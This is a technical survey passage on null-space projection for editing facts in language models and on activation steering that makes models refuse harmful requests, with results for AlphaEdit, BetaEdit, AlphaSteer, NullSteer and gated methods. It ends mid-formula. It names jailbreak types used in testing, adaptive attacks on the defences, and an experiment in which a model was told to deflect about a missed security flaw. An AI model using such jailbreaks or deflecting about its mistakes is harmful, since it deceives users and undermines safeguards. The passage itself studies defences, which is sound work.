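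The projector doesn't depend on the new facts, so it has to be computed only once per model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *FisherEdit* that this preparation still took 10.8 hours, and Eskandar and colleagues put it at about 56 hours for Llama 3 8B on a single A100 processor.

### The original results

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on three models released between 2019 and 2024. They made 2,000 edits to each in batches of 100, without resetting the model between batches. One of their two main datasets, CounterFact, replaces true facts with false ones and yields five scores. Two of these, fluency and consistency, rate the text the edited model writes. The other three compare the probabilities of answers. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity is the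 share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J 6B | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
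| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on every score, and by a wide margin on Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, that model kept its original scores on six tests of general ability, including MMLU, through 3,000 edits, while the other methods brought its scores close to zero after 2,000. But AlphaEdit also lowered specificity, by 7.6 points on GPT-J and 21.6 on Llama 3 8B. Even in the original paper, it was far from fully protecting facts about similar subjects, where one would expect an edit to spill over first.

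### A null space of inputs, not of outcomes

K₀ plays the same formal role as the robot's Jacobian, but it is a list of recorded inputs, so its null space depends on that sample. The Jacobian is derived from the arm's geometry and covers every motion the arm can make in its current pose, so its null space is a property of the map from command to outcome.

AlphaEdit's projector is therefore too permissive in one respect and too strict in another. It allows arbitrary changes for an input whose key lies outside the space that the sample spans, however important that input is. It also prevents any change to the output of W for the sampled keys, including changes that would have no effect on later layers. *MuEdit* (2026) describes the protection as holding "at the edited linear map". If it held exactly for every token of a text in every edited layer, later layers would receive the same inputs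 and the model's answer would not change. If some tokens are unprotected, the answer may still change, because attention can pass their changed values to the other tokens.

Eskandar and colleagues' method, LOKI, needs no sample because it uses the null space of W itself. In GPT-2 XL, W turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so at least 4,800 independent input directions have no effect on its output. Adding a vector from this null space to any key would leave the value unchanged, but LOKI changes W instead, which can change the value. For example, if W = (1, 0), the second entry of a key has no effect on the output. Adding the edit D = (0, 1) to W acts only on that entry, yet it changes the output for the key (1, 1) from 1 to 2.

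Eskandar and colleagues also prove that the null space of the keys seen in training lies inside the null space of W. Guaranteed protection would require the reverse, with the null space of W inside that of the keys, so that no protected key had a component in the directions that the edit uses. LOKI therefore lacks a guarantee like the robot's, and the evidence for it is its test results, with average scores up to 14% better than those of earlier methods.

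### Leakage

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank. An exact projector would therefore block every edit, and AlphaEdit can change facts only because it treats small eigenvalues as zero.

The two-entry example shows the drawback of this. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are 4 and 0.01, so the keys in K₀ use both directions, but the second eigenvalue falls below the threshold. Without the penalty on size, the projected edit is DP = (0, 1). It makes the full change needed for the new fact and leaves the output for (2, 0) unchanged, but it changes the output for (0, 0.1) by 0.1, about as much as MEMIT's nearly identical edit did.

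Liu and colleagues measure leakage as ‖DK₀‖, the total change in the protected values. If every direction that the projector keeps has an eigenvalue of at most ε, then

‖DPK₀‖ ≤ √ε · ‖DP‖

For ε = 0.02, leakage can be up to 14% of the size of the edit. The threshold limits leakage only as a fraction of that size, and the sum of many edits can become very large. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing over the course of 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, with or without the term for earlier edits, and often exceeded MEMIT's.

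AlphaEdit leaks more than MEMIT despite having a projector, probably because it drops the term λ‖DK₀‖², so only the penalty on size limits changes in the directions the projector keeps. With the settings Liu and colleagues used, the penalty on a change along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 is 150 times the squared change in MEMIT and 10 times in AlphaEdit.

### Why protecting earlier edits protects everything else

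The term for earlier edits, ‖DPKₚ‖², is meant to keep new edits from overwriting old ones. Liu and colleagues noticed that it also preserves general ability, although it contains no general knowledge. They attribute this to the size of the accumulated edit.

For example, suppose two edits have keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each must change its output by 1 when it is applied. The smallest first edit is (1, 0). The smallest second edit is (½, ½), but it also changes the first fact's output by ½. Together they add up to (1.5, 0.5), which has length 1.58. If the second edit must leave the first fact alone, it becomes (0, 1). This edit is larger, but the total is now (1, 1), which has length 1.41. The total is larger without protection because the parts that the edits share add up each time.

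Liu and colleagues prove that protecting earlier edits makes the accumulated edit smaller whenever no two edits pull the weights in opposing directions. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B without this protection, efficacy was zero and the MMLU score was 10, roughly what a model gets by always choosing the same letter. With protection, efficacy was 95.6% and the MMLU score was 59.8. Doubling MEMIT's λ, or protecting random keys instead of the earlier ones, worked less well. Both reduced the accumulated edit somewhat but made the edits themselves less successful.

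The keys of different edits must also be reasonably distinct. Edits in CounterFact usually have different subjects, so their keys differ. When Liu and colleagues took the key from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", efficacy on Llama 3 8B fell to 54.7% after 300 edits and to zero after 2,000, even with protection. Several edits about the same person would probably have the same problem.

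### The repaired objective

BetaEdit restores the term that AlphaEdit removed. It minimises

‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₁‖DPK₀‖² + λ₂‖DP‖² + ‖DPKₚ‖²

so it penalises whatever gets past the projector. It also computes P from the keys of the sample and of all earlier edits together, and does so again after every 1,000 edits. In the robot's terms, each finished edit joins the list of tasks that later ones must not disturb.

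Liu and colleagues compared the methods over 10,000 edits, made one at a time, and gave MEMIT the same protection for earlier edits. They also measured efficacy more strictly, requiring the new answer to be the most probable of all answers. ZsRE, a second dataset, consists of questions and answers.

| Model | Dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
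| Qwen3 4B | CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | CounterFact | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | ZsRE | 93.2 | 0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | ZsRE | 90.0 | 0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | ZsRE | 0 | 88.3 | 92.5 |

AlphaEdit kept working through more edits than MEMIT on GPT-J, but MEMIT lasted longer on the two newer models. After 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT's efficacy was still 87.1%, while AlphaEdit's had fallen to zero. BetaEdit needs both of its additions, since removing either one caused Llama 3 8B to collapse within 5,000 CounterFact edits.

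Even BetaEdit did not fully protect what the models knew about subjects similar to the edited ones. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 8B had an MMLU score of 57.4, only a few points below its score early in the run, but its accuracy on prompts about similar subjects had dropped from 21.8% to 10.2%. For Qwen3 4B, that accuracy dropped from 14.0% to 3.8%. There was no such loss on ZsRE, which tests unrelated questions instead. Damage from these edits seems to concentrate near the edited facts, where a general test like MMLU would hardly detect it.

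### Repeating the experiments

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the released code and got nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity as Fang and colleagues. On Llama 3 8B, efficacy was 99.3% and specificity 69.0%. But fluency was 8–15% lower than in the original paper, and consistency was only a fraction of the original figure, because the models wrote incoherent text. Part of the problem was a likely fault in the text-generation code, which also affected the unedited models. Replacing that code seemed to repair the unedited models but not the edited ones. They could not determine whether another fault or the edits themselves caused the rest. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity would not reveal such damage, because they only compare the probabilities of two given answers.

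Suresh and Hariharan's longer runs are difficult to interpret. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested, no better than choosing at random between the old answer and the new one. After 10,000 edits, it had risen again to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3 8B, but stayed near 48% in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B. It would be strange if 5,000 more edits had repaired a broken model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

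Other measurements cast doubt on the drop. Sugawara and Okada report an efficacy of 97.1% for GPT-2 XL after 5,000 edits, and Liu and colleagues report 95.9% for GPT-J by their stricter measure. The evidence for a collapse is stronger for Llama 3 8B, in which Liu and colleagues also found one. In the reproducibility study, that model's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which here covered both safe and unsafe prompts, also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Rewriting enough facts can evidently change which prompts a model refuses, even if none of the edits concern refusal.

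AlphaEdit also failed on some newer models. It worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, with an efficacy of 99.8% and a specificity of 80.0% after 2,000 edits, but efficacy was only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. Phi-3 hardly distinguished true from false answers in this test even before editing, so its result is weak evidence about the method. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this invalidates the calculation. If so, the rescaling is more likely to spoil the new value than the protection, because an unchanged output stays unchanged after rescaling.

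### How much the projector contributes

Yang and colleagues found that on Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen of the thousands of directions have eigenvalues above the threshold, so the projector P removes very little and is almost the identity matrix. Switching P off and keeping everything else hardly changed the scores. The penalty on the size of the edits mattered much more. When this penalty had a very small weight, the edits grew by many orders of magnitude and the model collapsed.

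Sugawara and Okada's results for GPT-2 XL are consistent with this. After 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had almost the same specificity (64.43% and 64.42%), but AlphaEdit had higher efficacy (97.1% against 90.8%). Fang and colleagues, however, found that adding the projector to MEMIT and two other methods improved general ability by 42.65% on average. The projector may help methods that have little else limiting their edits but add little to AlphaEdit, which already penalises the size of its edits and their effect on earlier ones.

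Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the projector with a penalty based on outcomes. If u lists all the changes to the edited weights, the KL divergence between the original and the edited model's next-token probabilities is approximately

½uᵀFu

for small changes, where F is the Fisher matrix. The null space of F would be an outcome null space like the robot's, since it contains the edits that leave the probabilities unchanged to this order. F is far too large to compute, so FisherEdit keeps only its diagonal, which it estimates from 1,000 MMLU questions. It then penalises each weight's change in proportion to its entry.

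On Llama 3 8B, over three runs of about 1,000 edits, FisherEdit improved generalisation from 90.2% to 92.7% but barely changed specificity. It improved specificity more on RippleEdits, which tests other facts about the edited subject, raising it from 33.4% to 42.3% on Olmo 3 7B.

### Edits that the projector weakens

The projector acts on the key of the new fact as well as on the protected ones, so it weakens an edit whose key lies mostly in the protected space. For a single edit, the share of the intended change that gets through is

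σ²/(σ² + 1)

where σ is the length of the key after projection. If the new key in the earlier example is (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), σ is 0.1 and the edit achieves only 1% of its goal. Without the penalty on size it would achieve all of it, but DP would have to be (0, 10), which changes the output for the protected key (0, 0.1) by 1, as much as the edit itself. This is the robot's algorithmic singularity again.

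Few edits suffer from this because the default projector removes so little. But when Yang and colleagues made the protection stricter by lowering the threshold so that P removed more directions, specificity rose while efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The extra directions evidently contained parts of the new facts' keys as well as the old ones'. A language model may use much the same directions for the fact being changed and for its neighbours, in which case no threshold can separate them.

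Merging edits from several sources can also weaken the protection. Sugawara and Okada had ten clients, such as hospitals that can't share their data, make 500 projected edits each to GPT-2 XL. An existing merging rule multiplies each client's edit by a weight matrix M on the right. Even if DPK₀ is zero, DPMK₀ may not be, because M can turn a protected key into one that the projector doesn't remove. The part of the merged edit outside the approximate null space had 14% of the whole edit's length. Specificity was 60.2%, down from 64.4% when all the edits were made in one place, and efficacy was 79.7%, down from 97.1%.

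An unweighted average of the clients' edits still has P as its right-hand factor, so it preserves the constraint, but averaging weakens each edit, and efficacy dropped to 31.2%. Sugawara and Okada's rule instead weights the edits using statistics that the clients share about their projected keys. This restored efficacy to 94.7% and specificity to 66.4%. They also tried merging unprojected edits and applying P once afterward, which raised specificity from 64.3% to 71.9% but lowered efficacy from 90.8% to 82.5%.

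## AlphaSteer: refusing harmful requests and leaving harmless ones alone

Adding the refusal direction to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lowering the steering strength doesn't separate the two effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several refusal directions at several strengths and found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together over the whole range.

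*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computes the added vector from the activation itself instead of using a fixed one. The vector is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. The projector comes from AlphaEdit, but the protected set is now a sample of harmless prompts.

### An added vector that depends on the prompt

Plain steering adds a·r to every activation, where r is the refusal direction. AlphaSteer replaces r with the product of a matrix and the activation:

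h' = h + a·Dh

Each steered layer has its own square matrix D. For harmless prompts Dh should be zero, and for harmful prompts it should equal r.

Let the columns of H₀ be the activations of the sampled harmless prompts, and let those of H₁ be the activations of harmful ones. Harmless prompts stay unaffected if DH₀ = 0. Sheng and colleagues therefore build a projector P from H₀, in the same way as AlphaEdit's from K₀, and set D = MP. This keeps DH₀ close to zero whatever M is, so they can use M to produce refusals, and choose it to minimise

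‖MPH₁ − R‖² + μ²‖MP‖²

where every column of R is r. The second term keeps the matrix small, like the damping in the robot's law. Setting the derivative to zero gives

M(PH₁H₁ᵀP + μ²P) = RH₁ᵀP

and therefore

D = RH₁ᵀP(PH₁H₁ᵀP + μ²P)⁺

This is simpler than it looks. All the columns of R are the same, so D is the column r times a single row wᵀ, and

Dh = (w·h)r

The vector w uses only directions that P keeps, and its dot product with the harmful activations is as close to 1 as the penalty allows. AlphaSteer therefore always adds a multiple of the same refusal direction, and w·h, a kind of harm score, sets the size of the multiple.

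### An example in three dimensions

Suppose activations have three entries and the sampled harmless ones are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). P then keeps only the third axis. If the only harmful activation is (1, 0, 1), then without the penalty w = (0, 0, 1) and D = r(0, 0, 1), so the added vector is r times the third entry. This is exactly r for the harmful activation and zero for both harmless ones and any mixture of them, such as (3, −2, 0).

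The penalty reduces this somewhat. Sheng and colleagues set μ² to 10, so a single harmful example would receive only an eleventh of r. With 2,000 examples like it, each would receive 0.995r.

New prompts may not fit the pattern. A harmless prompt with the activation (1, 0, 0.2) receives 0.2r, which could make the model refuse at a high strength. An unusual harmful prompt at (0, 1, 0.1) receives only 0.1r, and the model may well answer it. Changing the strength can't fix both errors, because the harmless prompt is always steered twice as strongly as the harmful one. An activation with a negative third entry would be steered away from refusal. The method works only if all kinds of harmless prompts stay close to the plane spanned by the sample and harmful prompts lie well outside it.

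### Results on three models

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their harmless sample had about 14,000 prompts, mostly everyday instructions, with 900 problems from the MATH training set. The harmful sample had 2,000 prompts. They computed r from 720 harmful prompts by subtracting the average activation for the prompts the model answered from the average for those it refused.

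For the safety test, they disguised 100 harmful questions using seven types of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks used amoral role-play, prompts evolved by a search algorithm, ciphers, optimised strings of tokens, text encodings, repeated rewriting by a second model, and requests hidden inside an innocent task. The harmful sample contained none of these attacks and none of the test questions. GPT-4o judged whether the model had refused.

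Utility is the average of the scores on AlpacaEval, XSTest, and 100 questions each from MATH and GSM8K. The XSTest score here is the share of safe prompts the model answers. In the table, "plain vector" means adding r to every activation.

| Model | Version | Attacks refused (%) | XSTest | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 49.4 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 | 67.1 |
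| | Plain vector | 100 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 37 | 65 | 29.1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92.7 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 20.6 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 67 | 96 | 77.6 |
| | Plain vector | 100 | 71.6 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 19.7 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 65 | 95 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 24.7 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 44 | 79 | 63.8 |
| | Plain vector | 99.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
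| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 48.5 | 43 | 79 | 62.4 |

(For Llama, the paper prints averages of 48.0% and 91.9% for attacks refused, but its seven individual scores give the figures above.)

AlphaSteer came close to the plain vector's protection with a small fraction of the loss in utility. In every model, it also had a higher average refusal rate and higher average utility than all four baselines. On Qwen, the baseline that refused the most attacks (86.6%) had a utility of 33.9, and the one with the highest utility (63.9) refused only 47.1%. One baseline, CAST, scored zero on both mathematics tests because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests. Training Llama to refuse, with the same amount of data, took 20 minutes, compared with 90 seconds for AlphaSteer. The trained model did worse on both measures, refusing 68.6% of attacks and scoring 56.9 on utility.

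Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Each mathematics question is worth a full point, so Llama's three-point gain on GSM8K is probably chance, and a real loss of the same size would be just as hard to detect. Scores on XSTest and AlpacaEval fell slightly in all three models, which suggests a small but real decline. The judge could label replies only "reject" or "jailbreak", so incoherent replies to an attack probably counted as refusals. In one published example, the plain vector produced gibberish in reply to an encoded request, whereas AlphaSteer produced a normal refusal.

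AlphaSteer was weakest against requests written in cipher. Llama refused 63% of these with AlphaSteer, up from none, while the plain vector raised refusals to 100%. The full refusal direction was evidently enough to make the model refuse, so the harm score must have been too low for many of these requests, as it was for the harmful prompt at (0, 1, 0.1). AlphaSteer has the same weakness against attacks that scramble the characters or words of a request. At a strength of 0.4, Llama refused between 0% and 15% of requests in three of the four variants. At 0.5, the strength used in the main test, it refused between 84% and 100%. For a more ordinary attack with readable text, a strength of 0.1 was enough to make it refuse 99% of requests.

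Sheng and colleagues also let an attacker who knew about the steering optimise against it for 200 steps. Llama refused 95.5% of the requests with AlphaSteer, compared with 57.5% unsteered. With the plain vector, it refused only 79.5%, even though that vector had stopped every attack on Llama in the main test. The researchers attribute AlphaSteer's advantage to the more complex geometry an attacker has to overcome, but they do not test this explanation.

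The method produced similar gains in two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one model size. Sheng and colleagues say that its effect on larger models and on large reasoning models is unknown.

### What the harmless sample protects

If DH₀ is exactly zero, steering at any strength leaves the sampled activations unchanged. Those activations come only from the last token of each prompt, so if the model is also steered at earlier prompt tokens or at tokens of the answer, the added vector is not guaranteed to be zero there. For prompts outside the sample, it is guaranteed to be zero only if their activations lie in the space that the sampled activations span.

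For each harmless test prompt, Sheng and colleagues computed the share of the activation's squared length that lies in the protected directions. For Llama, these are the 1,638 of 4,096 directions with the largest eigenvalues. The average share ranged from 0.959 to 0.993 across layers. At 0.959, the remaining 4.1% of the squared length corresponds to 20% of the length, about as much as in the harmless prompt at (1, 0, 0.2). Only the part of this remainder that lies along w causes any steering, and that part can be small because the remainder can be spread over more than 2,000 directions.

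AlphaSteer's results depended heavily on the number of harmless prompts in the sample. With 3,000 prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's utility fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered fell from 91.2% to 58%. With 1,000 prompts, the method became more like the plain vector, with even lower utility and the share of attacks refused rising to 99.7%.

A small sample of harmless prompts lets AlphaSteer protect those prompts perfectly, but it protects new harmless prompts worst. A thousand activations can fill at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,096 directions empty, more than the roughly 2,457 that AlphaSteer uses. DH₀ is therefore exactly zero. A larger sample fills more of the space and may leave only an approximate null space, as in AlphaEdit, but it gives much better protection in practice.

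The sample doesn't have to include every subject. When Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from it, the average share of a mathematical activation inside the protected directions fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Accuracy on mathematics tests stayed within two points in five of the six model and test combinations, and fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen on GSM8K. Activations from ordinary instructions apparently cover most of the directions found in mathematical ones. The safe prompts in XSTest are a harder case because they resemble harmful ones, and the XSTest score fell much more than the GSM8K score when the sample shrank to 3,000.

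### How many directions to protect

Instead of AlphaEdit's fixed threshold, AlphaSteer treats a fixed share of the directions as empty, normally the 60% with the smallest eigenvalues, however large those are. Sheng and colleagues varied this share on Llama:

| Directions treated as empty | Attacks refused (%) | XSTest | GSM8K | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8 | 92.8 | 81 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92.4 | 92.4 | 80 | 67.3 |
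| 60% | 92.7 | 91.2 | 84 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 97.9 | 88.4 | 78 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 98.8 | 78.0 | 33 | 42.1 |

The choice of percentage hardly matters between 30% and 60%. At 90%, Llama refuses 98% of the cipher attacks instead of 63%, so harmless prompts must also use, to some extent, the directions that distinguish those attacks. Utility drops by about four points, which is a mild form of the conflict between tasks in robotics.

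At 99%, the projector removes only about 41 directions, so the method is little more than a least-squares fit to the harmful prompts. Utility then falls to 42.1, so fitting D to harmful prompts alone does serious damage. AlphaEdit's projector made far less difference on Llama 3 8B, but it removed only a few dozen directions, while AlphaSteer's normally removes more than 1,600.

### Tests by other researchers

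Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, compared AlphaSteer with their own method and other steering methods on 12 models, using prompts chosen because unsteered models had handled them wrongly. They combined refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones into an F1 score, which is 1 if the model makes no mistakes. AlphaSteer scored highest of the existing methods, averaging about 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the unsteered models and 0.77 for LLM-VA. AlphaSteer kept 94.5% of the models' performance on six tests of language and mathematics, less than the 98% to 100% in the original experiments.

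AlphaSteer helped little when a model already refused too much. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7% of the harmful prompts in this test but refused 53% of the harmless ones. AlphaSteer is designed to leave activations on harmless prompts unchanged, so it also leaves the model's refusals of those prompts unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues explain this differently. They found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts is nearly perpendicular to the one separating refusals from answers. They argue that a method which only rescales the answer direction can therefore reduce harmful answers only by refusing more harmless prompts, and vice versa. This is true of adding a plain vector, but not of AlphaSteer, which computes its harm score with w and adds r, and works even if the two are perpendicular. LLM-VA does something similar by changing the weights so that a layer's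 output along the answer direction follows its output along the harmlessness direction.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable test of AlphaSteer in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. They used steering to reduce the toxicity of models' text, with only 32 sentences in each training set. They averaged activations over all tokens because this worked better for AlphaSteer than using only the last token. For every method, they chose the setting that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%.

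| Model | Toxicity, unsteered (%) | Constant vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 16.3 |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that AlphaSteer did better than a constant vector on one model and worse on two, and their own method beat it on all three. They blame overfitting, since the number of entries in D grows with the square of the activation's length. But when every harmful example has the same target r, w and r determine D, so the number of free entries grows only in proportion to the length. Overfitting is still likely, because 32 sentences are far too few to determine a w with more than a thousand entries. They are also too few to show which directions harmless text uses, and Sheng and colleagues had already found that 3,000 prompts weren't enough for that. The test provides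 little evidence about how AlphaSteer performs with a large sample, but it shows that the method is a poor choice when data are scarce.

The harmless prompts most likely to be refused by mistake are probably those closest to harmful ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) included such prompts in a test called *PatchBench*. For each of eight models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered, 400 in total. For each prompt, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the request but give it a harmless purpose, and five reuse its key words in a harmless context. A precise defence would refuse the original and all 19 variants and answer all ten neighbours.

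They applied AlphaSteer and three other steering methods to four of the models. Some methods that blocked the harmful variants well also made the models refuse many of the harmless neighbours, even where MMLU scores had barely moved. This result covers the four methods as a group, so it doesn't establish how precise AlphaSteer is. It does show that the good mathematics scores in the original experiments aren't enough to establish that.

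### NullSteer: the same projector for models that read images

If a model accepts images as well as text, an attacker can compute small changes to an image's pixels that make the model more willing to comply with a harmful text prompt. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts AlphaSteer to defend against such attacks. Its method, NullSteer, computes the projector from activations on harmless image-text pairs. It also replaces the single target vector r with a separate target for each harmful example, taken from a case in which the model refused.

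NullSteer's objective also includes a term meant to suppress harmful directions, which Zhu and colleagues find by masking the most influential parts of the image and recording how the activation changes. As printed, however, the term rewards added vectors that are close to these directions, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. Removing the term made little difference, raising the success rate of the strongest attack on MiniGPT-4 from 7.3% to 8.4%.

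The main comparison is with ASTRA, an earlier method for steering these models without a null-space projector. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, averaged over four limits on how much the attacker may change the image.

| Model | Undefended (%) | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 48.6 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 54.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71.5 | 11.2 | 9.5 |

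In a test with 110 text prompts, NullSteer is ahead in every comparison, but only by about two points. In their summary for the 2026 CVPR conference, Zhu and colleagues report an average reduction of over 15% on MiniGPT-4. This matches the relative improvement over ASTRA, while the reduction from the undefended model is much larger. On prompts that invite toxic text, NullSteer lowered LLaVA's average toxicity score from 84.8% to 31.5%, which is still a problem. At the third of the four limits, an attacker who knew the defence and optimised against it succeeded on MiniGPT-4 in 19.3% of cases, compared with 13.6% for an attacker who didn't.

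NullSteer largely preserved general ability. Its scores on two tests of image understanding and on XSTest stayed within two points of the unsteered models', and the largest loss was 1.4 points. ASTRA, which uses no projector, also stayed within about two points.

NullSteer also seems to need surprisingly few harmless examples. Zhu and colleagues report that utility stops improving at about eight harmless activations, whereas AlphaSteer did badly with 1,000. Eight activations span at most eight of several thousand dimensions, so a projector computed from them blocks almost nothing. If the number is right, something else must be protecting the harmless prompts. Perhaps the altered images produce activations so unusual that a matrix fitted to them hardly responds to normal images. Running NullSteer without the projector would test this, but the published ablations all keep the projector and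 remove only terms of the objective.

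## Steering only when and as strongly as needed

AlphaSteer needed about 14,000 harmless prompts to find the directions it should leave unchanged. Another way to protect harmless prompts is not to steer them at all. This requires a gate, a rule that determines for each prompt or token whether steering applies. When the gate is closed, the activation doesn't change, so no null space is needed. The gate offers no protection when it is open, so side effects depend on how often it opens by mistake and how far the activation moves when it does.

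### One switch for the whole prompt

Conditional activation steering (CAST), a 2025 method, works with two vectors. The steering vector v produces the behaviour, and a second vector c represents the kind of prompt that should trigger it. As Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe it, CAST measures how closely the activation h points in the direction of c,

s = (h·c) / (‖h‖·‖c‖)

and steers only if this cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Suppose c is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so CAST adds the whole steering vector. An activation of (2, 4) has a similarity of 0.45, so CAST adds nothing, although the two activations are close together.

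CAST's all-or-nothing switch may explain why it scored zero in mathematics, rather than just low, with all three models in the AlphaSteer experiments. If all the problems in a subject cross the threshold, even narrowly, each one receives the full refusal vector.

CAST did much better in the toxicity test by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. It reduced the toxicity of Qwen2.5 7B's text from 29.4% to 11.1%, further than a constant vector did, while the MMLU score stayed at 74. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, toxicity fell from 25.5% to 11.5% and MMLU from 60.8 to 59.1. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell only from 18.5% to 14.1%, whereas a constant vector reduced it to 4.5%. Gemma's MMLU score and perplexity also hardly changed, so CAST probably didn't steer the model on most of the toxic prompts. These MMLU scores are weak evidence, because the test capped the loss in MMLU for every method. Still, CAST can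 evidently leave general knowledge intact when its threshold suits the task. The zeros in mathematics may be due to one badly placed threshold rather than a flaw in conditional steering.

### A gate for every token

A text can begin harmlessly and turn toxic later, so one decision per prompt is coarse. Dynamically scaled activation steering, the method that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues propose, computes a number g between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer. For an added vector, it works as follows:

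g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

h' = h + g·a·v

The values of w and b come from a classifier trained to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones (the control set). Nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, so the classifier learns from each sentence's average activation. With 64 examples in more than a thousand dimensions, it could separate the two groups by chance, so the activations are first reduced to five dimensions.

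| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Constant vector | Same vector with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Toxicity (%) | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| | MMLU | 60.8 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity (%) | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| | MMLU | 53.1 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Toxicity (%) | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| | MMLU | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.0 |

At these settings the gate allows stronger steering for the same loss on MMLU, but doesn't reduce that loss. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, g stays around 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength. A bad gate therefore brings back the side effects of constant steering, but it is less likely than a switch to ruin performance on a whole subject.

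In an experiment that used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content, the gate kept unrelated text close to the original but didn't keep the steered text sensible. The steering vector pointed from sentences about bananas towards refusals. Given the prompt "Once upon a time", the unsteered model began a story about an old man and his two sons. With the constant vector, it wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class in a program. With the gate and twice the strength, it again began a story about an old man and his children. On the prompt "A monkey loves eating", which the unsteered model continued with bananas, one gated continuation switched to numbered text files.

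### Text that is neither honest nor dishonest

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, also decide token by token whether to steer, but they train their classifier only on the target behaviour and its opposite. They told Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and had it answer the affected user. In one version they instructed the model to report the mistake truthfully, and in the other to deflect. They trained the linear classifier on 50 such scenarios. Its weights, scaled to length one, give the steering direction d, and its decision boundary gives a threshold m. A token needs correction if the component of its activation h along d, y = h·d, is less than m.

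They compared two corrections. One moves the token to a fixed target s on the honest side, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

h' = h + (s − y)d (target)

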